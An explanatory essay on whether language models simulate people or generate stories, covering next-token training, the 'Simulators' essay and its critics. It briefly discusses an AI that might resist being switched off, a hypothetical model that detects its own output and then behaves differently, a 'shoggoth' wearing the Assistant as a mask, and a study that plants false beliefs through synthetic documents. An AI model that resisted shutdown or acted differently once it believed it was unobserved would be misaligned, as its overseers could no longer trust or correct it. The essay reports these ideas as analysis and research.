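# Do language models tell stories or simulate people, and could simulating people amount to superintelligence?

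## How language models produce text, and the question in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots and software agents such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers and essayists disagree about what a model does when the text includes a person. Some think the model continues the text the way similar texts usually go, so the person does what such characters usually do. Others think the model works out what someone with that person's knowledge, aims and abilities would say or do next.

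The disagreement bears on the larger claim that a system that can simulate very capable people, at high speed and in large numbers, would behave much like a superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Judging the claim requires some knowledge of how language models learn and write.

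### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

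In training, developers feed the model real text and, at every position, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that true token:

loss = −ln p(true next token)

Suppose the training text is "the engineer opened the valve" and the model is predicting the last word. If it assigns "valve" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.9 the loss falls to 0.11, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Adding the losses of two tokens is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities. Two tokens at 0.5 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.45, and −ln 0.45 is 0.80, which is 0.69 plus 0.11. A lower total loss therefore means that the model assigns a higher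 probability to the whole training text.

This rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. Suppose "valve" follows in half of all such cases and "door" in the other half. A model that assigns each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, while one that assigns 0.9 to "valve" and 0.1 to "door" has an average loss of 1.20. The average loss is lowest when the probability of each continuation matches how often it occurs after the preceding text.

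A model needs knowledge to match those frequencies well. Jurafsky and Martin ask what a model could learn from filling in the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2", or from naming the author of *A Room of One's Own*. They also give the example "The professor said that he", which may teach a model to expect professors to be men. The loss measures how closely the model's predictions match what people wrote, which includes arithmetic, prejudices and many stories.

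### From prediction to a rollout

A program that assigns probabilities to tokens can generate text by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, computing new probabilities for the longer text, and drawing again. In the textbook's illustration, the model draws "all", and "the" then becomes the most probable next token, at 0.77. A text made this way is called a rollout. Jurafsky and Martin explain that always taking the most probable token produces dull, repetitive prose, so most systems still draw at random, usually with the odds shifted towards the more probable tokens.

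*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes two activities that the phrase "next-token prediction" covers. In training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even if its earlier guesses were wrong. When it generates text, in what is called a rollout, it continues from its own earlier output. If it writes that the engineer has been drinking, the rest of the text builds on that detail, so ten rollouts from the same opening can describe ten different engineers.

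The prompt is the opening text that a user supplies for the model to continue. Many tasks can be written as prompts. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", then "Charles" is a probable next token, and "Darwin" is a probable token after that.

### Base models and post-training

A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it can be odd to talk to. The journalist Kelsey Piper tried one for her column in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small and now very old model, and it continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year". The details are invented, but they sound like a history textbook. The model treated her question as part of a document and continued it.

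Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training it. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but from a collection of instructions paired with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to produce responses like the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

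*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full development of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training the larger base model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 47 days on more than 5 trillion tokens, and post-training took about nine more days. From that base model, the team made a version that reasons at length and one that answers directly. It also made smaller versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the last part of the base model's training. Even before post-training, then, a recent base model has been trained on a fair amount of text in which an assistant solves a problem.

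People disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from each stage of training. Piper credits almost all the intelligent behaviour to the work done after next-token training. A reader commented on her column that nearly all the information is in the base model, and that later training only changes how likely the model is to produce particular outputs.

### Reinforcement learning and written reasoning

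One experiment helps with that dispute and shows each step of the method. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied reinforcement learning to a base model without instruction-tuning it first. The model produced 16 rollouts for each problem in mathematics, programming or logic. A fixed rule checked each final answer by comparing it with the known solution or running the code against tests. The model also earned credit for putting its reasoning between two markers before the answer, but the reasoning itself was not scored.

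The method scores each rollout relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring the format credit), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right rollout then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the right rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, with a further penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. If all 16 answers are right, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that Olmo 3 consumed, reports that Olmo 3's developers removed prompts the model already solved too often. It also found that producing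 the rollouts took more time and energy than updating the model.

DeepSeek's model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, after training that rewarded right answers and gave it no human examples of reasoning to copy. This lends some support to Piper's view, though the base model could already solve some of the problems, which lends some to the reader's. During training, the model's reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to stop, write "wait" and go back over its steps.

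Most leading models now write reasoning of this kind before they answer. The reasoning is ordinary rollout text, and the answer depends on it as on any other earlier tokens. But it doesn't have to look like anything a person would write. DeepSeek-AI's model sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought. In the next version, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made performance slightly worse.

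### The engineer and the failing project

Suppose someone gives a model the opening of a text in which a brilliant engineer has a week to save a failing project and has just asked for the drawings. The model has to write what comes next.

A language model writing about an engineer with an urgent repair to make could write what such engineers do in stories. She works through the night, snaps at a colleague, notices a dripping tap and suddenly sees the answer. The repair works with minutes to spare. A phrase that sounds like a repair is enough for this passage, because the novelists and screenwriters who set the pattern didn't have to build anything.

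The model could instead write what a real engineer would try. She reads the test logs, looks for the one fault that would explain the others, calls the supplier, drops a feature, and tells the client that the project will be late. The project may still fail. To write this well, the model needs something that functions like engineering knowledge, and it needs to portray this particular engineer accurately, including what she would overlook.

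The story-generator view, a label for a position several authors have argued, predicts the dripping tap. The rival view takes its vocabulary from the 2022 essay "Simulators", which used "simulation" to cover far more than simulating people. The engineer's case concerns only the simulation of a person.

Next-token prediction can push a model toward simulating people or toward telling stories. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a recorded interview in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks silently before answering. The transcript contains the answer but not the thinking, and a model that could work out the physics would predict the answer better than one that could not. In a thriller, though, a novelist decides what an engineer does next, so a model would predict the text better if it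 understood novelists.

### Training, mechanism and effect

Arguments about the engineer tend to confuse three questions: what training rewards, what happens inside the model, and what effects the output can have in the world.

Different stages of training reward different things. Next-token training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the word that actually came next, whether the text is a thriller or an accident report. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the scorer checks. If the scorer simulated the engineer's design and rewarded only designs that hold, the dripping tap would add nothing to the reward.

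None of this establishes what happens inside the model, because training that rewards prediction can produce any mechanism that predicts well. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten that answers people who call a model "just" a next-token predictor. He notes that evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is thinking about the sum, not about reproduction. He draws a closer parallel with predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. Nobody concludes from that theory that people don't really do arithmetic.

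Alexander's example of what happens inside a model is the line break. In fixed-width text, the model has to predict when a line will end, because the line break is itself a token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), examines how Claude does this. In Alexander's summary, the model represents quantities such as its position in the line as points along coils in a six-dimensional space, and it compares them by rotating the coils. It does not consult a table of how often a line break follows a given word.

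This refutes the argument that a system trained to predict tokens can only be shuffling word statistics. It doesn't support the opposite argument either, that a model trained on text by and about engineers must be simulating engineers. Alexander thinks that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model", and it may, but keeping count of characters in a line is much simpler than planning a repair. A model of the world could also be largely a model of how stories go.

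Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, give cleaner evidence that models can do the same task by different mechanisms. They trained language models, most of them small, to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 successive rearrangements, stating the order after each one. The models that learned the task used one of two methods. Some merged neighbouring rearrangements into one, then merged the results, and so on. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which is easy to compute and rules out half the possible orders, and then computed the rest. Two models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different methods.

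Models that used the merging method alone generally coped better with longer sequences. As far as Li and colleagues could tell, neither group replayed the moves one after another, which is what most people would mean by simulating the game. The task is artificial, and the experiment doesn't show whether models use the same methods on situations described in ordinary language. But it does illustrate how a model that has stored many scenes about engineers and a model that can reason about pumps might have nearly the same loss on ordinary fiction, yet perform differently on a project unlike any in the training text.

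The effects of a language model's output depend on what the output is connected to. While writing her column, Piper asked Claude to find a base model that would run on her laptop, and it installed GPT-2 within five minutes. In another window, Claude was modifying a video game for her. When the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error, read the message and fixed the fault. Claude did all of this by outputting tokens, and other software carried out the commands they contained. The reader who objected that every such model still predicts next tokens was right about the form of the output, but with that software the output could also repair a game.

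A language model's text has effects only if a person or program uses it, even if the model has simulated an engineer in perfect detail. A stock plot twist can do harm if a program executes it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns performance, so a system could meet it or miss it whether it tells stories or simulates people. The mechanism still matters for predicting how the system will behave on a project that nobody has tried it on.

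## The simulators view

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, a writer using the name janus published an essay called "Simulators" on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The essay grew out of many hours of generating text with GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained to predict the next token, and it uses "GPT" as a general name for such models. People who worried about advanced AI already had names for the forms it might take, such as agent and oracle, but janus thought none of them fitted GPT.

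### Agents, oracles, genies and tools

In this older vocabulary, an agent does whatever furthers its objective. An oracle answers questions truthfully. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. A tool, such as Google Maps, does one particular job.

GPT can write characters who behave like agents. Given a prompt about a smuggler who has to get radioactive material across several borders, it will continue with plans for bribes and visas. But it will just as readily write the customs officer who catches him, and both characters disappear if the scene changes, so no single objective accounts for everything the model writes.

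janus argues against seeing GPT as an agent whose objective is accurate prediction. Such an agent would have reasons to make text easier to predict, to improve itself and to stop people switching it off. Next-token training doesn't reward any of this, because the model predicts text that people have already written and its predictions can't influence what comes next. The argument doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own rollouts.

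An oracle would have to prefer true answers, but next-token training rewards realistic ones. A model that predicts people well will repeat their mistakes, and it may continue a question without answering it, as GPT-2 did with Piper's question. janus also complained that researchers who thought of GPT as an oracle tested it on short questions with known answers and overlooked its ability to keep a process going for hundreds of pages, with each output becoming part of the next input. Following commands, as a genie does, and doing particular jobs, as a tool does, are just two more patterns that the right prompt can bring out. This part of the essay is dated, because developers have since post-trained models to answer questions helpfully, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT looks much more like an oracle than GPT-3 did.

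### The simulator and its simulacra

The essay's alternative separates a rule from what it produces. The trained model is the rule, and it produces texts in which people talk, plan and make mistakes. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters and processes in the text simulacra.

janus mainly compares GPT to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails, but we attribute knowledge of the material to the students, not to the laws. On this view, asking whether GPT knows some fact is a badly formed question, because one prompt may set up a character who knows it and another a character who doesn't. janus also uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, though the rule that produces them doesn't move.

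The laws of physics govern how any starting state evolves, including states that have never occurred. GPT likewise continues prompts that nobody has written before, which is why janus rejected the description of it as a copy of the people in its training data. If someone describes a new person in a new room with a new problem, the model will continue from there.

The essay acknowledges that the comparison is loose in two places. First, a page of text leaves out most of what determined the next word. The prompt about the engineer doesn't include the test logs, so the model has to invent their contents when the text reaches them. Second, many different rules may fit a limited sample of text equally well but give different predictions on unfamiliar text. The model could easily have learned a rule that is wrong for the engineer's project.

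Janus uses this picture to derive the "prediction orthogonality thesis". Bostrom's original orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If it's also possible to predict an agent without sharing its goals, then a model trained to predict can produce agents with any goals. It can make them as incompetent as the text requires, but only as competent as its own power allows. The thesis therefore removes one possible obstacle to simulating a brilliant engineer, namely that the model might need to share her goals. It leaves open whether any actual model is powerful enough. It also assumes that training has produced a system that only predicts, rather than one with some other aim that happens to predict well in training.

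The essay doesn't restrict simulacra to people. It mentions rocks and weather, and points out that much of what a model predicts, such as the year in a timestamp, isn't decided by anyone. It also applies "simulator" to models trained on pixels or game states, and an appendix compares GPT with SimCity, human imagination and physics.

The simulators view also covers stories. janus observes that ambitious villains fail through some oversight because that is how such stories go, and that a model will put obstacles in a character's way for the sake of the plot. The implied author behind the characters has different intentions from theirs. So the engineer who notices a dripping tap and suddenly sees the answer is as much a simulacrum as the one who reads the logs and calls the supplier. A person can accept the whole simulators view and still think the model is telling a story.

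### Role play and the game of 20 questions

Within a year, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) wrote an academic version, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which *Nature* published that November. They credited janus and wanted to let people discuss chatbots using ordinary words such as "believes" and "wants" without attributing beliefs and wants to the program.

The simulators view starts from how a developer can turn a base model into a chatbot. Before the conversation, the developer adds a hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample exchanges. The model continues the text in the same style, so it plays the assistant's part. That part can change as the conversation grows. If a user steers it towards a love triangle, the model may soon be playing a rejected lover, because the training text contains many such characters.

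Shanahan and colleagues think a language model is more like an improviser than an actor who knows his part before he goes on stage. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. A person would choose an object at the start, such as a teapot, and answer accordingly, but the model chooses nothing in advance and makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues say that the model similarly maintains a "superposition" of characters, meaning a range of possible characters that narrows as the text goes on.

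They add that a model could easily commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. A current model's written reasoning can serve as that monologue. Once "teapot" appears there, the later answers have to fit it. Likewise, an engineer whose plan is written down early in the reasoning is a more definite character than one whose plan emerges a word at a time.

Regenerating replies can also separate different kinds of falsehood. Suppose a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup says that France are the reigning champions. If it gives the same answer on every attempt, it is playing an honest person with out-of-date information. If it names a different country each time, it is making things up. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may also be consistent within one conversation, but it lies about the mileage to a buyer who doesn't know the mileage and about the age to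 one who doesn't know the age, so someone who plays both buyers in turn can expose the lies.

### A simulation inside the model, or only in the text

The word "simulation" suggests a program that contains a small copy of something and steps it forward in time. Weather services do this when they divide the atmosphere into cells and compute what happens next in each. One critical review of janus's essay on LessWrong took the word in this sense and argued that language models almost certainly don't work that way.

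The reviewer's example was a text in which a cryptographic hash comes before the data it belongs to. A hash is a scrambled summary that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. Whoever made the text started with the data, computed the hash and put the hash first. Replaying those steps doesn't help a model that has only the hash, because it must work out the data, which the person never had to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky bases his claim that such models are predictors, not imitators, on cases like this. The reviewer also pointed out that human actors do a lot of thinking that isn't their character's. They read up on the period, or solve a problem with their own knowledge and then adjust the solution to something the character might have thought of.

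Defenders of the essay answered that it concerns the text and makes almost no claims about the model's internals. On this reading, the state of the simulation is the text so far, each step adds one token, and the essay leaves open how the model chooses that token. janus later agreed, writing that people who found the essay controversial had mostly misunderstood it. One commenter distinguished behavioural simulators, which imitate the outputs of a process, from procedural simulators, which imitate the process itself. The commenter thought that base models at their best clearly belong in the first group and probably not in the second.

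The academic definitions fit this modest reading. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether simulacra are represented inside the model. *Heads or Tails* (2025), a paper on the theory of simulation, counts a simulation as successful when a likeness of the original appears to an observer, so the likeness depends partly on the observer.

The modest reading is easy to defend, but it has less content. The reviewer asked what it rules out, and whether AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, is also a simulator, since it too works through game positions one after another. A defender replied that AlphaZero, given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, would not go on playing like Carlsen. It would play the moves it rates most likely to win. GPT continues in the manner of what came before, so its knowledge and skill should vary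 with the prompt. The modest reading therefore does make a prediction about models, but that prediction doesn't help us decide whether the engineer's repair would work.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes a stronger claim, using a story continued by a base version of Claude. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and in the model's continuation he gives her a lukewarm one. The paper says that writing this requires a model of what both characters believe and want, and of the story's implied author. That may be true, but betraying a friend over a job is also a familiar plot, and a model that had learned only how such plots go could have written the same sentence.

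### One engineer or many possible authors

Ryan Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, objected that "a simulation" suggests one world and "a simulacrum" suggests one person in it. Even a very capable language model's prediction corresponds to neither, he argued, because many people in different circumstances could have written the text so far.

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave an OpenAI model the opening of a news item in which the senator John McCain "was seen bartending at a seedy nightclub". Someone who expects the model to simulate McCain will predict the wrong continuation. From a few quick samples, Greenblatt estimated that the model assigned about a 90% probability to the text coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. With more text, that probability might rise to nearly 100% while the model still couldn't identify which of the paper's writers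 wrote the piece or when it appeared.

The probability of the next token is then an average over possible sources, with each source weighted by how likely it is given the text so far:

P(next token) = sum over sources of P(source) × P(next token if that source wrote the text)

In the engineer example, suppose the opening is 70% likely to come from a thriller and 30% likely to come from an account of a real project. Suppose also that the next sentence mentions a dripping tap in one in ten thrillers and one in a thousand real accounts. The overall probability of a dripping tap is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0703, nearly all of it from the thrillers. If the model writes the tap, the probability that the text is a thriller rises to 0.07 ÷ 0.0703, or 99.6%. From then on, the model writes the engineer as a thriller heroine, with the abilities that thriller writers give their heroines. A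 model needn't do this calculation explicitly. Greenblatt doubts that a model could keep track of every possible author, but he expects larger models to have estimates for prolific writers with a distinctive style.

A reader replied that "simulator" had always meant something that simulates a range of possible worlds, which narrows as the prompt supplies more information. Greenblatt agreed that this was the correct reading of the essay. He objected that it doesn't match the usual meaning of the word, but acknowledged that this was a narrow point. A few months later, Shanahan and colleagues described the same idea as a superposition.

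So the two sides hardly disagree about the model. The point still matters for anyone who wants a particular expert's advice from a model. A prompt that names a brilliant engineer selects all the kinds of document that might open that way, rather than the engineer herself, and in many of them the author knows little engineering.

### Good prediction without good rollouts

Greenblatt's other objection is that a model can predict text very well and still generate unrealistic text. He constructed a model that does this.

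We can modify an existing language model by adding one new token that never occurs in real text. Until the token appears, the modified model gives it a probability of 1% at every step and reduces all other probabilities by 1% to make room. Once the token has appeared, the model produces nothing else.

The adjustment barely shows in the loss. Real text never contains the new token, so at every position the true next token now has 0.99 times its former probability:

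extra loss per token = −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01

That is about the difference between giving the right word a probability of 0.5 and giving it 0.495.

In a rollout, however, each draw has a 1% chance of producing the token. The chance of avoiding it for 1,000 draws is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

So 99.996% of 1,000-token rollouts contain a token that no person ever wrote, and half contain it within the first 69 tokens. The model doesn't have to repeat the token after that. It could do anything, because no training text includes the token, so what the model predicts after it can't affect the loss.

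The failure shows up if one adds the losses instead of averaging them. Over 1,000 tokens, the extra loss comes to about 10, so the model assigns a real text of that length a probability about 23,000 times lower than before. Developers usually quote the loss per token, which makes a small fault repeated at every step hard to see.

Greenblatt's second construction doesn't require a fault in the loss. In it, every training text starts with 30 tokens that are a hash of the next 30, which are random. No practical model can work out the data from the hash, so even a very good one has to guess. But a model can easily check afterwards whether the hash matches the data, which it always does in training and almost never does in the model's own rollouts. A model could therefore detect that it was reading its own output and behave differently from then on, with no change in its loss. Only a perfect predictor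 couldn't do this, because its rollouts have exactly the same statistics as real text.

Both models are hypothetical. Ordinary training pushes the probability of a token that never occurs towards zero, so a real model is unlikely to have the first fault in that form. Greenblatt mentioned that, in practice, models generating at their unadjusted probabilities often fell into repetition that real text almost never contains, but he wasn't confident that this was the same effect. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, cites a 2025 finding that models can describe how opinion is distributed in a group more accurately than they can reproduce that distribution by sampling. This finding shows that a model can have information about people that its rollouts don't reflect, although describing a distribution isn't quite the same as predicting the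 next token.

The essay claimed that rollouts become harder to tell from real text as a model gets closer to perfect prediction. Greenblatt agrees that a perfect predictor's rollouts would be indistinguishable from real text, but denies that getting fairly close to perfect prediction guarantees much about the rollouts. A defender of the essay replied that janus didn't usually leave the model to produce long rollouts alone. A person chose between branches and sometimes edited the text, and under that supervision the model could resolve story threads it had started much earlier.

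Reinforcement learning changes the situation because it scores finished rollouts. A fault that ruins nearly all of them would lose the model nearly all its reward. But reinforcement learning doesn't reward the model for producing text that resembles human writing.

### The case for saying only "predictor"

In *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes doubted that the new vocabulary was worth having. She preferred to say that a model predicts which token would come next in its training data, and to think carefully about what that data contains.

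One mistake Barnes had encountered was the suggestion that, instead of asking a hypothetical perfect model for help breaking into a computer, one could have it simulate the computer's screen and read off the secrets. She replied that the right continuation of a prompt is whatever would have followed it in the training data. If the prompt describes an expensive experiment that nobody has performed, the continuation would probably be a result that someone made up. In the engineer example, a perfect predictor would likewise write what people write about such repairs, which may differ from what would happen to the pump.

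Barnes had noticed that a model, given the title of a blog post and a question about its contents, will describe contents it has never seen. She had heard someone argue that no training could teach a model to distinguish this from reading a real post, because it simulates a person reading a web page in both cases. She thought this too was plainly wrong, since copying a passage from the prompt and making one up are different operations inside the model. A commenter who believed the remark was theirs explained that they had misunderstood which kind of invention she meant.

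Barnes called her post rough and said that perhaps nobody held the opinions it discussed. Those who replied accepted much of what she wrote but still defended the word "simulator". They argued that "predictor" doesn't convey that the training text comes from a great many people, which is why a model behaves so differently from one prompt to the next. Calling GPT a predictor also leads people to ask whether it is an agent that wants to minimize its loss, the confusion janus set out to remove. Greenblatt granted that janus's essay had probably improved LessWrong readers' thinking on average.

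Barnes's most far-reaching doubt was whether simulator and simulacrum would stay separate. A model that understood how developers build models might predict a text better by treating it as the output of a system trying to predict accurately, and by reasoning as that system would. An agent that started as one of the model's characters could then become part of how the model works. She considered this speculative. A defender replied that janus had distinguished two concepts and hadn't promised that the distinction would hold in every trained model.

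### Simulators after post-training

The essay and the role-play paper are mainly about base models. Shanahan and colleagues warned that the distinction between simulator and simulacra might begin to break down after reinforcement learning, which nearly every current assistant has undergone.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think that most of the simulators view still holds. In their account, next-token training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whom users then talk to. They describe two opposed opinions about the model behind the Assistant. Some people compare it to an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. Others imagine a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete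 their account is.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (April 2026) tested for a gap between simulator and character in a post-trained model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers trained the model on about 20,000 artificial documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. They then asked it about the subject, sometimes after telling it that it was Qwen3 and sometimes after telling it that it was Claude. If the model predicts its character, it should make Qwen3's mistake when it plays Qwen3 and answer correctly when it plays Claude. If the model is the character, it should use all the information from its training and answer correctly in both cases.

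The results fell in between. The model made most of the harmless errors about obscure biochemistry more often as Qwen3 than as Claude. It made dangerous errors, such as one about when a toxic compound can form, much less often. In another test, the researchers taught the model facts about 2025 and that Qwen3's knowledge ended in October 2024. It then declined to answer questions about 2025 in 5% of cases as Qwen3, 2% as Claude and 17% when they asked it outright to play Qwen3.

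The researchers had expected a stronger effect and called the result negative overall. The model behaved mostly like Qwen3 itself and only a little like a predictor of Qwen3. Even that small effect might instead have occurred because the model treated the statement that it was Qwen3 as an instruction to act the way people say Qwen3 acts.

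## The story-generator view, and how it differs

On the story-generator view, a language model chooses each step of a text by how texts of that kind usually go, not by what the person in it would do. We can separate this view from the simulation view by changing the genre and the person one at a time. If the engineer, the pump and the fault stay the same but the opening reads like a comedy instead of a thriller, a simulation of the engineer should reach the same diagnosis, while a story generator may fix the pump in the thriller and flood the office in the comedy. If the text is still a thriller but adds that the engineer has never worked on pumps, a simulation should have her guess badly or phone someone who knows more. A story generator may still have her fix the pump, because thrillers often feature outsiders who see what the experts missed.

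The story-generator view conflicts only with the claim that models simulate people, since janus's broader sense of "simulator" covers stories too.

### Typical biographies, invented films and oral epics

The physicist Matt von Hippel explains language models through improvised theatre in *I've Felt Like a Hallucinating LLM* (2025), on his blog 4gravitons. He once played the villain in a story about the survivors of a fallen empire. His character had the only sword, while the others carried clubs and staves. As the group began to make peace, the others threw their weapons into the fire one by one, until only the villain was armed. Judged by his own interests, the villain had won. But von Hippel had no time to think, and he knew from years of stories what comes next at such a moment, so he threw the sword into the fire too.

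He thinks language models work by this kind of instinct. They give typical advice, which sounds confident and covers the usual points. If a model writes your biography, it writes a typical one, which may not match your life even if your real biography was in the training text.

The burning of the sword illustrates the difference between acting on a character's interests and following the direction of a story, but that difference is hard to see from outside. A real enforcer might also have burned his sword, out of shame or because he was tired of fighting, and the audience would have seen the same action. Only von Hippel's account of how he chose the action indicates that he was following the story.

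The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong looked for a case where the two views would lead us to expect different output. In *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023), he asked ChatGPT to write as fictional characters known for telling the truth, such as Spock from *Star Trek*, and review films that don't exist. ChatGPT wrote the reviews, whereas a truthful person would have said they had never heard of the films.

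Armstrong, who liked janus's essay but shared Barnes's doubts about taking it literally, thought the training text explained this better than simulation did. People online rarely ask about films that don't exist. When someone asks about a real film, those who haven't seen it mostly say nothing, so nearly all the replies come from people with opinions about it. A model trained on such exchanges will answer a question about a film even if the film doesn't exist.

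Several readers defended the simulators view. One thought ChatGPT was simulating a skewed sample of people, those who have an answer. Another pointed out that asking for Spock's review of the film implies that he has seen it. If someone asked for his review of "Warp Drives for Dummies", everyone would expect the writer to invent the book's contents. A third suggested that ChatGPT was simulating Spock in a world where the film exists, and added that since Spock is fictional, it isn't clear why ChatGPT should simulate a world without the film instead.

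I find it hard to blame ChatGPT for the reviews, since the request more or less told it to make things up.

Armstrong's other example is harder to explain away. He asked ChatGPT for details of a website he had invented, and it didn't make any up. When he asked it to compare that website with a second invented one, it described both with confidence. ChatGPT had no new information about the first website; only the form of the question had changed. People online often compare websites, but they hardly ever compare two that don't exist. This was one informal trial with an early version of ChatGPT, but the story-generator view predicts this kind of change in its answer.

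The political scientist Henry Farrell reaches a related view through the study of folklore. In *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he draws on Albert Lord's *The Singer of Tales*. In the 1930s, Lord and Milman Parry recorded singers in Yugoslavia who could not read but could perform a great many epics, some very long. The singers rebuilt each song at every performance from set situations, such as a council debating whether to go to war, and from stock phrases that fitted the metre, though they believed they were repeating it exactly. Once a singer had a phrase that solved a metrical problem, he kept using it.

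Farrell, who credits the comparison to Cosma Shalizi and Kush Varshney among others, thinks that language models have learned the stock parts of written culture in general. They tend to produce common patterns rather than rare ones, much as the singers reused their phrases. But he compares the model to the tradition, not the singer. A singer means something when he shortens the tale for a restless audience. On Farrell's account a model has no motives, so there is no point in wondering why it produced one phrase rather than another.

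Farrell's version of the view covers more than fiction. He suggests that programming and performance in mathematics olympiads are both largely a matter of fitting a common formula to a particular problem. This makes the view harder to refute, because a working program no longer counts against it. But the view still leads to a prediction, since Farrell suspects that models have sharp limits when a challenge is unexpected and no formula fits.

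### Character goals and author goals

Researchers who wrote story programs encountered the same distinction decades before language models. James Meehan, a doctoral student at Yale, wrote Tale-Spin in 1975 and 1976. The program gave each talking animal goals and relationships and computed what followed. If Joe Bear was hungry, he looked for food. If he thought Irving Bird was a friend, he asked him for a favour, and if they were less friendly, he offered a worm in return.

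Tale-Spin did simulate its characters, very crudely, and the results often weren't stories. In one attempt at Aesop's fable of the fox and the crow, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modern Literature* (2012), the crow notices that he is holding a piece of cheese, becomes hungry and swallows it. The fox then walks over, and the tale ends. The crow's behaviour makes sense, but Aesop's plot needs him to keep the cheese in his beak until the fox has flattered him, which a crow has no reason to do.

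In a comment on Wardrip-Fruin (2006), *The Story of Meehan’s Tale-Spin*, a teacher of interactive narrative wrote that characters who pursue their private goals rarely produce a story, only a record of problem-solving. A simulation of people is also limited by how well it models them. For example, he described a later version of the program in which the police want to know where a family has hidden some drugs. The rule for beating someone up to get information didn't require the police to believe that the person had it. Nobody in the family knew, so the police beat up every one of them in turn.

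Dehn (1981), in *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN*, called Tale-Spin a world simulator and proposed a program that would simulate the author's mind instead. Her example was *The Empire Strikes Back*, in which Han Solo and Princess Leia take refuge with Solo's old friend Lando when Solo's ship breaks down. A world simulator would have needed Lando from the start, already a friend and already dishonest. Dehn thought it more plausible that the writers needed Solo out of the way for a while, so that Luke Skywalker could do something heroic and later rescue him, and that they invented Lando to make that happen. An author who wants a good story may let things go badly for the characters, who want them to go well.

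Michael Lebowitz's program Universe, which wrote plots for soap operas, put this into practice. *Story Telling as Planning and Learning* (Lebowitz, 1985) explains that the program planned for the author's goals. One of them, "churn", was to keep two lovers apart. The lovers don't share this goal, but soap operas depend on it. To churn Liz and Neil, the program picked a plot fragment called "forced marriage", which needs a woman with a husband and a nasty father-in-law. Liz's father-in-law, Stephano, threatens her, and she tells Neil that she doesn't love him. Daphne seduces Neil, and Renee tries to kill Stephano. By the time Liz gets her divorce, Neil is involved with someone else.

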